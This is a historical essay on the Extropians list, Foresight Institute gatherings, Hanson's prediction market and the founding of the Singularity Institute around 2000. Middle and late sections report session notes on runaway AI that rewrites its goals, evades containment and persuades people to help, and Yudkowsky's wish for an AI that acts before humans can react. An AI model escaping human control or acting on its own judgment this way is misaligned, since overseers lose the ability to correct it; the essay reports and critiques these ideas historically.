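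Hanson gave up that morning, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory to test, but Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Hanson added that Drexler was similar. Drexler had written at length about nanotechnology and privately held dramatic opinions about how soon it would arrive and how fast things would then change, but as far as Hanson knew, he had never defended those opinions in public.

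At the 1994 Gathering, Drexler gave Foresight's members rough dates and answered their questions. The Gatherings could offer a chance to question people who would not argue by email. But anyone could join the discussion on the list, and the arguments stayed in an archive that strangers could read.

### A list for people with money

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote his first essay on the Singularity in November 1996. In 1998 he published *Coding a Transhuman AI*, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology of the Singularity Institute under its present name. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next one, until it surpassed human intelligence.

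A project like that needed programmers and money. On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible (*LIST: Singularitarians*). He called the Extropians list its "original parent" and repeated complaints that subscribers there said too little about what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the posts were poor.

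The new list was to open on 11 April. Its charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and the chronology repeats the March date. The charter almost certainly has the wrong month, because 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April a Sunday, and the announcement asked people not to post until April.

Yudkowsky approved every member himself. He wanted internet tycoons, AI researchers and science fiction authors, and he said frankly that brains were in greater supply than money. Poor enthusiasts would have to meet strict standards, while millionaires needed only to think they "might" be interested. He hoped the enthusiasts would become more practical and the tycoons more dedicated. Members could use a subject tag to say which conventions they would attend, so he saw the list as a way to arrange meetings as well as a substitute for them.

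The rules excluded philosophy, ethics and any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky sent people with such questions back to the Extropians list. He set up the new list to get a superhuman AI built, and its rules would have made it hard for members to ask whether building one was a good idea. Members also had to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the writer marked them as public, much as Foresight kept its weekends off the record.

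### "The Plan to Singularity"

Yudkowsky first told the Singularitarian list about his plan on 17 September 1999, the opening day of Foresight's autumn weekend, so he did not get the idea from the conversations there. He posted version 1.0 of the plan to the Singularitarian, Extropians and "transhuman" lists on 1 January 2000. A revised copy from April 2001 survives as Yudkowsky (1999), *The Plan to Singularity*. Some passages may have been written after January 2000, but those seeking somebody to found an institute must predate the institute.

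The plan depended on building a superhuman AI before nanotechnology was developed. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to war, and possibly to the end of all life in the solar system. He argued that nanotechnological weapons would lack the limits that made war between nuclear powers unlikely. He saw a superhuman AI as the best hope of preventing the catastrophe.

For each technology, he estimated when it would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started from a forecast of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler in 1995, and moved it earlier after reports of breakthroughs and new investment. AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money could speed it up fairly easily, and he set a target of 2005 to 2010. He thought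 uploading was too far behind to catch up.

Yudkowsky explained how to choose between actions with a simple rule. For each possible future $F$, multiply its value by the probability that it follows from action $A$, and add up the results:

$$V(A)=\sum_F P(F\mid A)\,V(F).$$

In Yudkowsky's example, one action gives a 30 per cent chance of a nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of the Singularity. Another lowers these chances to 20 and 45 per cent. If the war would be a loss of $W$ and the Singularity a gain of $S$, the second action is better when $0.10\,W > 0.05\,S$, that is, when the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done the arithmetic. He concluded that people should ask how far an action shifts the probabilities, and how much better one future is than the other. He argued, for example, that people who would rather reach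 the Singularity through uploading should not sabotage AI projects, because infighting would delay both and make war more likely.

This argument drew heavily on the ideas on which Drexler and Peterson had founded Foresight, though not necessarily on its meetings. Yudkowsky wrote that he had been living with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, which would be around 1991. He cited two papers and a discussion on the Extropians list for the danger of war. He treated nanotechnology as the main threat and AI as the way to escape it, whereas later writers on AI risk usually saw AI as the greater threat.

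He proposed a non-profit "Singularity Institute" to carry out the plan. It would accept grants and tax-deductible donations, and at first employ one or two full-time developers. In the long run he expected most of the money to come from Silicon Valley millionaires, because charities typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large donors. He estimated that the institute would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. It could open with $30,000 in the hope of raising more. With no money, three part-time volunteers could make slow progress.

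Yudkowsky still needed somebody to run the institute. He wanted to write the AI and was "extremely reluctant" to be the founder, since he did not think he had the personality for it. In the document he advertised for someone with charisma, drive and a talent for planning, and added that he would consider imperfect candidates. The board could meet online, because the cause had begun "in cyberspace" and the most likely members lived all over the world.

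In a section on what to do if nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky advised Singularitarians to make sure that "Zyvex and co." knew who they were. Zyvex was Merkle's new employer. Yudkowsky added that an endorsement from Drexler might help too. He apparently wanted close ties with Foresight's leading nanotechnologists but did not yet have them, and a Gathering was an obvious place to seek them.

### SL4

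Yudkowsky's other new list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from his scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, he complained that people kept using the scale for whatever fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. Someone at level two could calmly discuss exploring the galaxy, and he put New Age believers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them.

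SL4 was for people who had already absorbed the basic ideas and wanted to discuss superhuman AI. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. He remained on good terms with the Extropians, whose institute lent its server for SL4's first online chat.

One subscriber later recalled that SL4 split off from the Extropians list, and that its members spent much of their time arguing over whether advanced AI would be dangerous by default (*My Recollection of How This All Got Started*). Yudkowsky said it would be, and eventually convinced him. The subscriber remembers Peterson, Drexler and Hanson from that period but is not sure which of them were on the list. He doesn't date the arguments, so it is unclear from his account whether Yudkowsky already held this view in February 2000. In a plan posted a month earlier, Yudkowsky was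 still urging people to build AI as fast as they could.

### How the founders met

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who took Atkins's name when she married him. She introduced herself to the Extropians list that September, in *Introducing another Atkins*. She was thirty, came from Fürth in Bavaria, and had subscribed since the end of 1998, mostly without posting. She had met her husband on the list and moved to the United States in July. When she wrote, she was already a director of the institute.

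Her post is the best evidence for how two of the three founders met, because she was describing events in her own life soon after they happened. She did not say how either of them met Yudkowsky. The only source for that is an old Wikipedia article that survives in a blog copy, *Yudkowsky* (2005), according to which Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met on the Extropians list after several years on it. The claim is plausible, since all three used the list, but an unsigned encyclopedia article written years later is much weaker evidence than a statement by either man.

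The Wikipedia article gives 22 July as the founding date and Atlanta as the place, while the chronology gives 27 July. Yudkowsky's note in the revised plan confirms the month. The founders may have signed the papers on one date and the state may have registered them on the other, but this is a guess that only the incorporation record could settle.

The Atkinses provided the first money, so the institute's earliest donors apparently came from the Extropians list. Brian Atkins was also roughly the sort of tycoon Yudkowsky had hoped to recruit in 1999. Public donations had to wait until the institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, which Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* Foresight's website carried the same news (*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*) and called him a Senior Associate, so by then he had joined the group whose leading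 members he had once hoped to impress.

The founders soon abandoned much of the original plan. They no longer intended to create an AI industry or to develop the program in public, because Yudkowsky now believed that a small private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. He credited this change to the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had rushed out on 18 May 2000, in time for that month's Foresight Gathering.

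Yudkowsky had proposed the institute more than four months before the May Gathering, so the idea did not come from there. But in January he had no founder, board or money, and by the end of July he had found all three. The Gathering could have helped with any of them. Sabine Atkins remembered seeing another subscriber, Samantha Atkins (no relation), at "Eliezer's AI Plan to Singularity session", so Sabine had attended a session where he presented his plan in person. Samantha was new to the Extropians list and had recently become a Foresight Senior Associate.

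## The prediction market at the 1999 and 2000 Gatherings

Robin Hanson, who ran the 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity, wanted people to bet on such questions as well as argue about them. Foresight's members did so with real money at the Gatherings of May 1999 and May 2000, and the market prices are a rare record of what attendees believed.

### Hanson's case for betting

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward academics for being popular and eloquent, and only weakly for being right. He wrote the paper for a gambling conference in London and signed it as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, but gave a NASA email address. One of his examples was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, thirty years before geologists began to take the theory seriously. In a betting market, Wegener could have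 offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, which implies at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. Geologists who called his theory impossible would have had to bet against him or let that estimate stand.

Hanson did not claim the idea was new. Around 1651, doctors who used chemical remedies challenged the orthodox physicians to divide several hundred poor patients between them by lot and compare the number of funerals. Each side was to stake 300 florins on the result.

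According to his own list, *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson proposed the scheme in Foresight's newsletter in 1990, nine years before the institute's members traded, and replied to three letters about it in the next issue. In *Idea Futures*, an article for the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, he then appealed to people who felt that existing institutions treated cryonics and nanotechnology unfairly. He thought only people with such a grievance would bother to build a new institution.

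The market he described in *Extropy* starts with a bank that takes a dollar and issues two coupons. One pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020, and the other pays $1 if nobody does. Exactly one will pay, so the bank risks nothing. A buyer keeps the coupon she believes in and sells the other. If the first coupon trades at 23 cents, the traders together put the chance of a landing at about 23 per cent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. A judge named on the coupon eventually decides the claim, but traders can sell before then, and most probably will once the answer is clear.

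Bets on distant events tie up money for decades. Hanson proposed letting people stake ordinary investments. For example, a bank could accept a share in General Motors and issue two coupons, one redeemable for the share if the claim proved true and the other if it proved false. The winner would collect the share with whatever it had gained in the meantime.

Hanson also listed dozens of objections, including that too few people would trade and that American law banned this kind of gambling. To address the first, he suggested an automated trader, a program that always offers to buy and sell and adjusts its price after every deal. It would usually lose money, so a sponsor would have to fund it. He had already run a small market on that principle at Xanadu, a software company he advised. He recalled in *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* that employees and consultants there bet on cold fusion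 using a paper device on the common-room wall.

### How the Foresight market worked

The software for Foresight's market grew out of the Extropians' circle. In 1994 a group of technical people in Calgary, some of whom read *Extropy* and subscribed to the mailing list, began building a web game based on Hanson's article and emailed him about it. The game, which they later called the Foresight Exchange, used play money and, despite its name, had no formal connection with the Foresight Institute. Ken Kittlitz, the game's administrator, wrote in *Status of Idea Futures Project* (August 1999) that the same software had run the market at a recent Gathering.

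The Foresight Institute's *1999 Foresight Gathering "Group Genius" Weekend* presented the May 1999 weekend as a brainstorming event without podium speakers. The institute afterwards judged that betting had suited the format, but technical faults then stopped the market for some months. Members may therefore have been unable to use it at the September weekend, when the programme promised them a demonstration.

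By May 2000 the market was working again. Hanson, Kittlitz and Chris Hibbert were at the 2000 Gathering to help people with the software, according to the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). The institute put the stakes in a fund that tracked the S&P 500 index of American shares, much as Hanson had suggested. It planned to keep the market open all year, and members who wanted an account could post a cheque to the office.

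For each claim, the institute reported the highest price anyone had offered for a "true" coupon and the lowest price at which anyone would sell one, on a scale where a winning coupon pays 100. For the claim that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, these prices were 52 and 55.

Suppose a member thought the chance was 70 per cent. She could buy a coupon at once for 55. If she was right about the chance, she would gain 45 seven times out of ten and lose her 55 the other three times, so her average gain would be

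$$0.70\times 45-0.30\times 55=31.5-16.5=15.$$

That is 27 per cent of her stake, on top of any growth in the share fund. A buyer's average gain is her estimate of the chance, out of 100, minus the price. A member who put the chance at 40 per cent could sell at 52 and expect to gain 12. Anyone who put it at 53 or 54 per cent had no reason to accept either offer, so the institute told readers to treat the range as the members' collective estimate.

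Yudkowsky estimated that AI would arrive about twenty years before uploading, so anyone who agreed with him should have sold. The members who traded were almost evenly divided on the question, which he considered settled.

### The other prices

Three of the claims concerned the Feynman Grand Prize, which Foresight offered for molecular engineering. It is separate from the annual prize that Charles Musgrave won in 1993. According to a mailing-list post by Hal, who set up a play-money claim on the same prize, a winner had to design a robot arm that fits inside a 100-nanometre cube and can position its tip to within 0.1 nanometres, and a device for adding eight-bit numbers that fits inside a 50-nanometre cube. The winner then had to build 32 copies of each.

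| Claim | Price after the 1999 Gathering | Price after the 2000 Gathering | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman Grand Prize awarded by 2010 | 15–18 | 25–30 | False |
| Feynman Grand Prize awarded by 2015 | 30–40 | 40–50 | False |
| Feynman Grand Prize awarded by 2020 | 60–65 | 65–75 | False |
| Reliable computing elements made by protein synthesis techniques by 2015 | 81–94 | 50–60 | Depends on the wording |
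| An upload before 2030 | Not yet listed | 20–60 | Open |
| World product doubles between 2025 and 2030 | 30–38 | 25–50 | Open |

Nobody won the Grand Prize by any of the three dates, so every bet against it was right. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a false claim as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. With the middle of each price range as the probability, the three Feynman claims had an average score of 0.18 in 1999 and 0.26 in 2000. The prices therefore became less accurate over the year, and ended no better than answering 50 per cent. But the three claims amount to little more than one forecast, because they are closely linked: a prize that nobody has won by 2020 cannot have been won by 2010.

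The deadline for the protein claim has passed, but a judge would need the full wording to settle it. By 2015 biologists had built simple logic circuits from genes and proteins in living cells. A judge who accepted a laboratory demonstration might call the claim true, but one who wanted parts fit for a working computer would call it false. The members had become more cautious about the claim by 2000.

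Hanson wrote the claim on world product. He reasoned that if the economy's doubling time fell from 15 years to 5, something fundamental would have changed. Doubling in 5 years takes growth of almost 15 per cent a year, compared with less than 5 per cent for doubling in 15. If growth is only 3 per cent in the first year, it must average about 18 per cent over the other four. The claim is still open, but a price of 25 now looks much too high.

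Nobody has uploaded a human brain, and the deadline for the second upload claim is a little over three years away. The institute's summary gave no date for the claim about the first intelligence in a computer. That claim is already false if today's language models count as intelligent, because nobody made them by copying a particular brain. Traders who set a higher standard could still dispute this, which is a reason to define "intelligence" before trading begins.

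On his *Idea Futures* web page, Hanson called play-money odds "often too optimistic" and predicted that a real-money market would do much better. The forecasts for the Feynman prize don't support his prediction. Hal reported a play-money price that pointed to an award in the early 2020s, while the members' prices in 2000 reached even odds at about 2016. The two figures may be closer than they look, because the play-money price was an average that counted "never" as 2100, so a few pessimists could make it much later. Both groups expected the prize to be awarded, but nobody has won it.

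One failed forecast is weak evidence about a market's overall accuracy. *The Real Power of Artificial Markets* (2001), a letter in *Science*, assessed the Foresight Exchange over many claims and found that its prices corresponded well to how often the predicted events happened. Yet one of the prices in the letter put the chance that physicists would discover the Higgs boson by 2005 at 77 per cent, and they discovered it in 2012. Foresight's members traded too few claims to show whether their own market was accurate on average.

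### How little money it took

Members added $1,300 to the market in 2000, or $6.50 for each of the 200 people Foresight had planned for. At the 2000 Gathering one buyer, who thought the Grand Prize likely by 2010 and nearly certain by 2015, bought every Feynman coupon on offer below 90. Others noticed and quickly bid the prices down again. Hanson's theory predicts this, because an overpriced coupon gives anyone who disagrees a chance to profit. Yet all three prices ended the weekend higher than a year earlier. The buyer may have persuaded people, or those who disagreed may have run out of money or interest.

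The ranges need similar caution. When the range on world product widened from 30–38 to 25–50, the institute said the new odds reflected less certainty, but it is at least as likely that few people had posted offers. A single member could have narrowed the 20–60 range on uploading by offering to pay 35 for one coupon.

Only Senior Associates could trade, and becoming one required a pledge to Foresight of at least $1,250 over five years, nearly as much as all the members together added to the market in 2000. Anyone who thought Drexler's machines impossible could have made money from the Feynman claims, but only after making that pledge. The prices therefore measured the opinions of people who already took nanotechnology seriously.

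The law was one reason to keep outsiders away. Bell (2002), in the *Chapman Law Review*, explained that American courts generally look for three things in gambling: a prize, a payment to take part, and a result that depends more on chance than on skill. Bets on science clearly involve the first two, and no court had ruled on whether they involve the third. Federal regulators might also treat the coupons as commodity futures. They had agreed to leave alone one real-money market, at the University of Iowa, where accounts were limited to $500. Bell gave Foresight's market as an example of advocates who went ahead and hoped that the authorities would not notice or care. He wrote that there was little documentary proof and that he had only "qualified permission" to mention the market, although the institute had by then published the prices on its website.

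### Evidence about the people at the meetings

The 2000 report on the market confirms that both new claims grew out of the members' discussion of uploading and AI on the Friday evening. It doesn't identify or count the traders, so the near-even odds on uploading could reflect the views of only a few people.

In *Nanotech brainstorming weekend*, hal (1999) told the Extropians list in February that participants in that year's Gathering would include Drexler, Merkle, Vinge, Max More and Marvin Minsky. The following year Kittlitz forwarded Foresight's next invitation to the same list. It named seventeen people who had come in 1999, including Drexler, Merkle, Vinge and Kurzweil, but neither More nor Minsky. Foresight wrote the invitation to sell places and would hardly have left out Minsky, its most famous adviser, if he had attended. The messages also show that Foresight's weekends drew their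 audience from the mailing list, which was also the source of the market's software.

The market was still open in early 2001. In *Idea futures in Science*, a post about the letter on play money, the Foresight Institute urged members to play for real money online and hoped for trading in person at the next Gathering. By spring 2002, when Bell's article appeared, the institute had ended the experiment and was studying how to open a similar market to the public. According to the blog post *Prediction Markets Summit* (2005), Hibbert described a design for markets with more than two possible outcomes in December 2005.

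The Singularity Institute had little opportunity to use the prices, since it was less than two years old when the market closed. Yudkowsky had not used them in his plan for the institute, although members had been betting on the Grand Prize since May 1999. The dispute behind the first upload claim continued after the market closed. *Foresight 2010* (Peter, 2010) describes a lunch at a Foresight conference where Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether new minds would have many different goals, as in a society of uploads, or a single system of goals, as in Friendly AI. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humans.

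Neither of the two new claims was about whether AI would be dangerous, and a market of this kind would have been a poor way to estimate that. One objection Hanson listed in *Extropy* concerned a claim that nuclear war would destroy 90 per cent of the world by 2020. A trader who bets correctly on such a disaster will probably be dead or have nobody left to pay her. She therefore has little reason to buy the coupon at any price, however likely she thinks the disaster is. The same applies to a bet that AI will kill everyone.

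## The May 2000 Gathering on the Singularity

Foresight held a weekend gathering titled "Confronting Singularity" in Palo Alto, from the evening of Friday 19 May 2000 to Sunday afternoon. The members who bet on uploading that month were attending this gathering. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins also attended, two months before they founded the Singularity Institute, so if any Foresight meeting helped to start that organisation, it was probably this one.

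### A weekend of working groups

The organisers had settled on the theme by 17 February, when they sent a notice that Kittlitz forwarded to the Extropians list. They expected advanced nanotechnology, advanced machine intelligence and the end of ageing within one to three decades, along with surveillance that could detect what a person had eaten, drunk and smoked the night before. They were then planning for 300 people, but the Foresight Institute's event page, probably written later, gives 200. On that page, the organisers acknowledged that some people use the word "Singularity" for a future too strange to forecast. They disagreed, and wanted members to work out what could be known about it and how to influence it early. Bostrom had taken much the same position on the Extropians list in 1998.

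The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Registration Information* (2000) lists a fee of $395 for members who registered by 1 March, rising to $495 after that date and $595 from 2 May. Most meals were included, but the hotel cost another $105 a night. A newcomer who registered in May also had to become a Senior Associate, which brought the first year's cost to at least $845 before travel. One person who was going to be in Palo Alto that weekend decided to skip the event because of the price, and proposed meeting some attendees on Sunday evening instead. Lee Daniel Crocker, who copied the proposal to the Extropians list, had not planned to attend either.

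There were few conventional talks. Foresight used a method called PatchWorks, from the consultancy MG Taylor. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Process Description* (2000) explained it to members. Members would choose between at least a dozen parallel tracks. In some sessions, each person had an hour to write answers to three or more questions on flip charts, and then discussed them in a smaller group. Other groups received a problem and a suggested format for the answer. A volunteer called a "Memetic Engineer" took notes and delivered them to a team called the "Assembler", which typed them up. Organisers known as the "Brain" then decided which later groups should receive them. A group that received earlier work had to criticise it first. If its members approved, they could develop the ideas or start something new.

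Matt Taylor of MG Taylor was to lead four longer sessions, each building on the one before. Members would survey the situation, list the alternatives, test what each implied, and draft strategies for Foresight and for society. The organisers promised an action plan "with specific goals, dates, and commitments" by Sunday night. They also left most of Sunday afternoon open for sessions that members added themselves.

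They had scheduled more than a hundred groups, so passing results from one to another within two days would have been a very large job. None of the attendees who reported on the weekend mentioned an action plan. The members were also supposed to use the results to write a new version of *Engines of Creation* together. That summer one of them, Tom McKendree, was still suggesting on the Foresight Institute's news site how to organise such a book, so the weekend had probably not settled its format.

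### Bill Joy's article

Between the first announcement and the weekend of the gathering, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, publicly questioned whether anyone should be doing this work. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after they had both spoken at a conference.

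Joy's main worry was self-replication. In an interview with Casey Walker, he explained that earlier destructive technologies could not spread by themselves, but something that copies itself can keep spreading, like an influenza epidemic, until it reaches some limit. The harm may then be far out of proportion to the original act. The person responsible could be working for a government, for a company or alone, and might have meant well. He concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies, an approach he called "relinquishment".

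Foresight's members already knew about dangerous replicators because Drexler had described them in 1986. He had also argued that competition would defeat any ban, but now a well-known computer scientist was asking for one. Merkle restated Drexler's argument in an interview with the magazine *Ubiquity*, which Foresight reported that summer. He said that if 99.99 per cent of people obey a ban, the remaining 0.01 per cent will develop the technology, and they will be the least responsible. In an article that Foresight quoted in June, the law professor Glenn Reynolds added that researchers could work on nanotechnology secretly, with small budgets and in laboratories that are hard to find.

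Merkle overstated his case when he claimed that relinquishment is "not effective at all" unless it is completely effective. A ban that stops most researchers could still delay the technology by years. The delay might be worth having, depending on how much slower the remaining 0.01 per cent are and whether everyone else uses the time to prepare defences. Reynolds's point about secrecy is stronger, because nobody can count on a delay if they can't tell whether it is happening.

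Joy and Merkle had the chance to argue in person before the Gathering, on a panel at Stanford University on 1 April with Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec (The Integrity Papers, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, 2000). Christine Peterson had told Foresight's friends about the panel in advance. One of them, the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart, forwarded her notice to another mailing list and wondered whether people would become "collectively capable enough, soon enough" to deal with such problems (Engelbart, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, 2000).

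Foresight had announced the Gathering's theme in February, before Joy's article appeared, but Joy did influence the questions planned for discussion. In Taylor's second session, members were to discuss whether to embrace new technologies or "relinquish" some of them. Merkle and Neil Jacobstein revised Foresight's draft safety guidelines in the weeks after the article appeared. The organisers also invited Joy and tentatively scheduled him for a session on whether people who debug a human-level AI should first take the Hippocratic Oath.

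He attended but apparently left unconvinced. On 15 June *Nature* reported that he had called Drexler "naive" about the dangers of nanotechnology, although its journalist may have spoken to him before the weekend.

### The AI sessions

The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Expanded Topics List* (2000) contains more than sixty topics. Only about five were mainly about AI or uploading, while roughly twice as many were about nanotechnology and three were about intellectual property. The list is unusually informative because many of the organisers' entries include notes for the group to read before the gathering.

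Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, was scheduled for a session called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". He asked the group to assume that AI with human-level intelligence and self-awareness was possible and would probably arrive in 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. Such an AI could redesign itself much better than people could, so it would become more and more intelligent. It could also rewrite its own main goals. Voss found it hard to see how anyone could contain, control or outsmart it, since it could pursue those goals directly or by persuading people to help.

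He therefore suggested that people try to predict what the AI would want. They might consider which values a rational mind would adopt, how the AI's surroundings would affect its view of humans, or whether motives built deep into it would ultimately decide its goals.

One step in this argument is doubtful, because an AI that can rewrite its goals may have no reason to. If its goal is to cure diseases, changing that goal would leave more diseases uncured, which is a bad result by its present standards. Bostrom had made much the same point in 1998. If he was right, people should worry most about the values that programmers put in at the start, and Voss's question about built-in motives was the most useful of his three.

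Yudkowsky agreed with Voss that an AI could improve itself until it far surpassed humans, but he drew almost the opposite practical conclusion. In his plan for the Singularity, he left it to the AI to "decide what to do next" once it had improved itself enough. Describing the last stage in an August 1999 message to the Extropians list, he wrote that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory.

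He meant this to be reassuring. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised 2001), Yudkowsky predicted "a madhouse" if the change happened in public and took longer than a few milliseconds. So the speed and independence that worried Voss were part of Yudkowsky's aim. He was in a hurry because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology if nanotechnology arrived before AI. But that danger makes a fast, uncontrolled AI the better choice only if the AI is likely to decide well, which was what Voss wanted to discuss.

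J. Storrs "Josh" Hall proposed a session on machine ethics titled "Machine Rights". He thought it would be stupid to build "hyperintelligent superhuman sociopaths", and he rejected two ways of keeping machines in check. The first was to program them with fixed rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Hall thought such rules made the machines slaves, and that a truly intelligent robot would find loopholes in them, just as companies hire clever people to find loopholes in tax law. The second was Moravec's proposal to tax the machines for the benefit of humans after they had overtaken people at everything. Hall expected superhuman machines to get around such arrangements too.

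Hall wanted machines that knew right from wrong and wanted to do right. He admitted that this would be hard to program. Linguists thought they understood what language is, yet programmers still struggled to give it to machines, and moral philosophers couldn't even agree on what ethics is. Hall hoped that a new theory of how people know what is right would help. He wanted the AI, with its superior wisdom, to see that what people called right really was better, not just a rule that suited them.

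Hall's proposal was closer to Yudkowsky's plan than Voss's worries were, because Hall and Yudkowsky both relied on a superior mind to reach good decisions for itself. Bostrom's objection applies to both, since a machine could understand human ethics perfectly and still not want to follow it. Hall at least saw that someone would have to build in that desire. He asked whether people could make machines "want to do the right thing", and treated that as an unsolved problem.

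The session on superintelligence was titled "Robotics". The organisers hoped that Marvin Minsky would lead it, and they listed Bostrom as its "Memetic Engineer", the official note-taker. The group's unsigned notes divide AI into three problems. Input and output were trivial, because cameras, microphones and robot arms already existed. For hardware, Moravec had estimated that the human brain performs $10^{14}$ operations a second, while others put it at $10^{17}$ or more. A factor of a thousand is only ten doublings, or about fifteen years if computers double in speed every eighteen months, and nanotechnology would provide far more than either figure.

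The remaining problem was software. The notes suggested using nanotechnology to scan living brains in great detail, and then programming computers to use the same methods as the human cortex. Members were to discuss how hard this would be, and whether an AI that improved itself would quickly become a superintelligence or run into diminishing returns.

On this approach nanotechology comes first and makes AI possible. Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first, and hoped to design it from a theory of intelligence instead of copying one from a scan. His plan would have been pointless if AI had to wait for nanotechnology, since the war he feared would by then be possible too. Diminishing returns mattered just as much to him, because a small team's AI would have no sudden advantage if each improvement made the next one harder.

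Yudkowsky would have agreed with most of the notes for the uploading session. Their author, probably Voss, expected full AI to come before uploading because it would be much easier, and thought that developing uploading might even require superhuman intelligence. People could try to keep up by adding AI to their own brains, but the author expected an AI without a human brain attached to overtake them soon. If humans could not join the machines as equals, the author thought it was even more important to discuss whether humans could defeat the machines or would not need to.

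### Private money, longer lives and nanoweapons

Voss was scheduled for four sessions, on runaway AI, learning machines, uploading and life extension. In the session on learning machines, he planned to distinguish knowledge that people type into a computer from a computer's ability to learn for itself. He thought researchers neglected learning, although a machine that learned well would gather the knowledge as a by-product. This was a criticism of projects like Cyc, whose creator Foresight had scheduled as its AI speaker the previous autumn.

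The life extension session had the subtitle "Let's not be the last generation to die". The group was to discuss how to deal with the anger that would result if early treatments for ageing were so expensive that the richest 1 per cent lived much longer than the poorest half. Members were also to go through the risks to their own lives and a long list of precautions, including diet, exercise and "effective cryonics preparations".

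The organisers listed Luke Nosek for a session on encrypted private currency and whether governments would make electronic cash worse for privacy. Nosek and Peter Thiel, who later became a major donor to the Singularity Institute, were co-founders of the company that became PayPal. The programme doesn't prove that Nosek attended, and there is no sign in the records of this weekend that he introduced Thiel to anyone. Nick Szabo was to talk about "smart contracts", agreements built into software so that breaking them is expensive. Dewayne Hendricks was to describe building wireless networks in Tonga, where he could start afresh without American regulations.

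Merkle and Jacobstein led the sessions on nanotechnology safety. Merkle believed that engineers could prevent gray goo accidents with a design he called the broadcast architecture. The replicating machines carry no plans of their own and depend on instructions sent from outside, so they stop if someone switches off the signal. The organisers also asked members to read a new paper by Robert Freitas on how fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere.

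Deliberate weapons were a harder problem, because their makers would leave out such safeguards. Merkle thought that defenders would need countermeasures ready before the weapons appeared, probably a few decades later, and that some of the analysis should perhaps not be public. Jacobstein asked whether a ban on offensive nanoweapons could work. He pointed out that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were imperfect, and asked whether the world would be better off without them. He also raised the risk that a ban would leave the countries that obeyed it vulnerable to those that did not. Foresight's nanotechnologists had a specific engineering proposal for preventing accidents, but Voss had nothing comparable for runaway AI.

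### Who came

Marvin Minsky appears three times on the topics list, each time marked "tentative", and he did not attend. The organisers also marked Joy, the writer Eric Raymond, the economist David Friedman and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson as tentative, but all four attended. They are among fifteen people in the captioned photographs on the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), seven of whom had been marked tentative. The other eight include Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, Jacobstein and Matt Taylor.

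Foresight's photographs show only fifteen of a planned 200 guests, chosen from the better-known ones. Posts to the Extropians list help identify others. Brian Atkins, Robin Hanson and Don Klemencic all wrote that they had attended. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer whom the organisers had listed as tentative, reported meeting Hanson, Greg Burch and "Eli, finally", meaning Yudkowsky. In *extropian sociality*, Broderick (2000) also thanked Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, for paying for his flight from Australia.

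The topics list is the only evidence that Bostrom attended. The earliest Gathering talk that the Future of Humanity Institute records for him was in April 2001, and he could easily have missed the 2000 session. No attendee's report confirms that Voss or Hall was there either, although both evidently wrote their notes with care.

Yudkowsky was not on the topics list, but he could have added a session, since the organisers encouraged members to do so. Or the session of his that Sabine Atkins remembered may have been at the next Gathering, in September, the month she wrote.

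### What the attendees reported

Five days after the gathering ended, a subscriber to the Extropians list asked how it had been. Brian Atkins's reply is the fullest surviving account. He thought the gathering was "great" for networking, funding, and meeting people he had known only by name. He did not say whom he had met or whether anyone had offered money.

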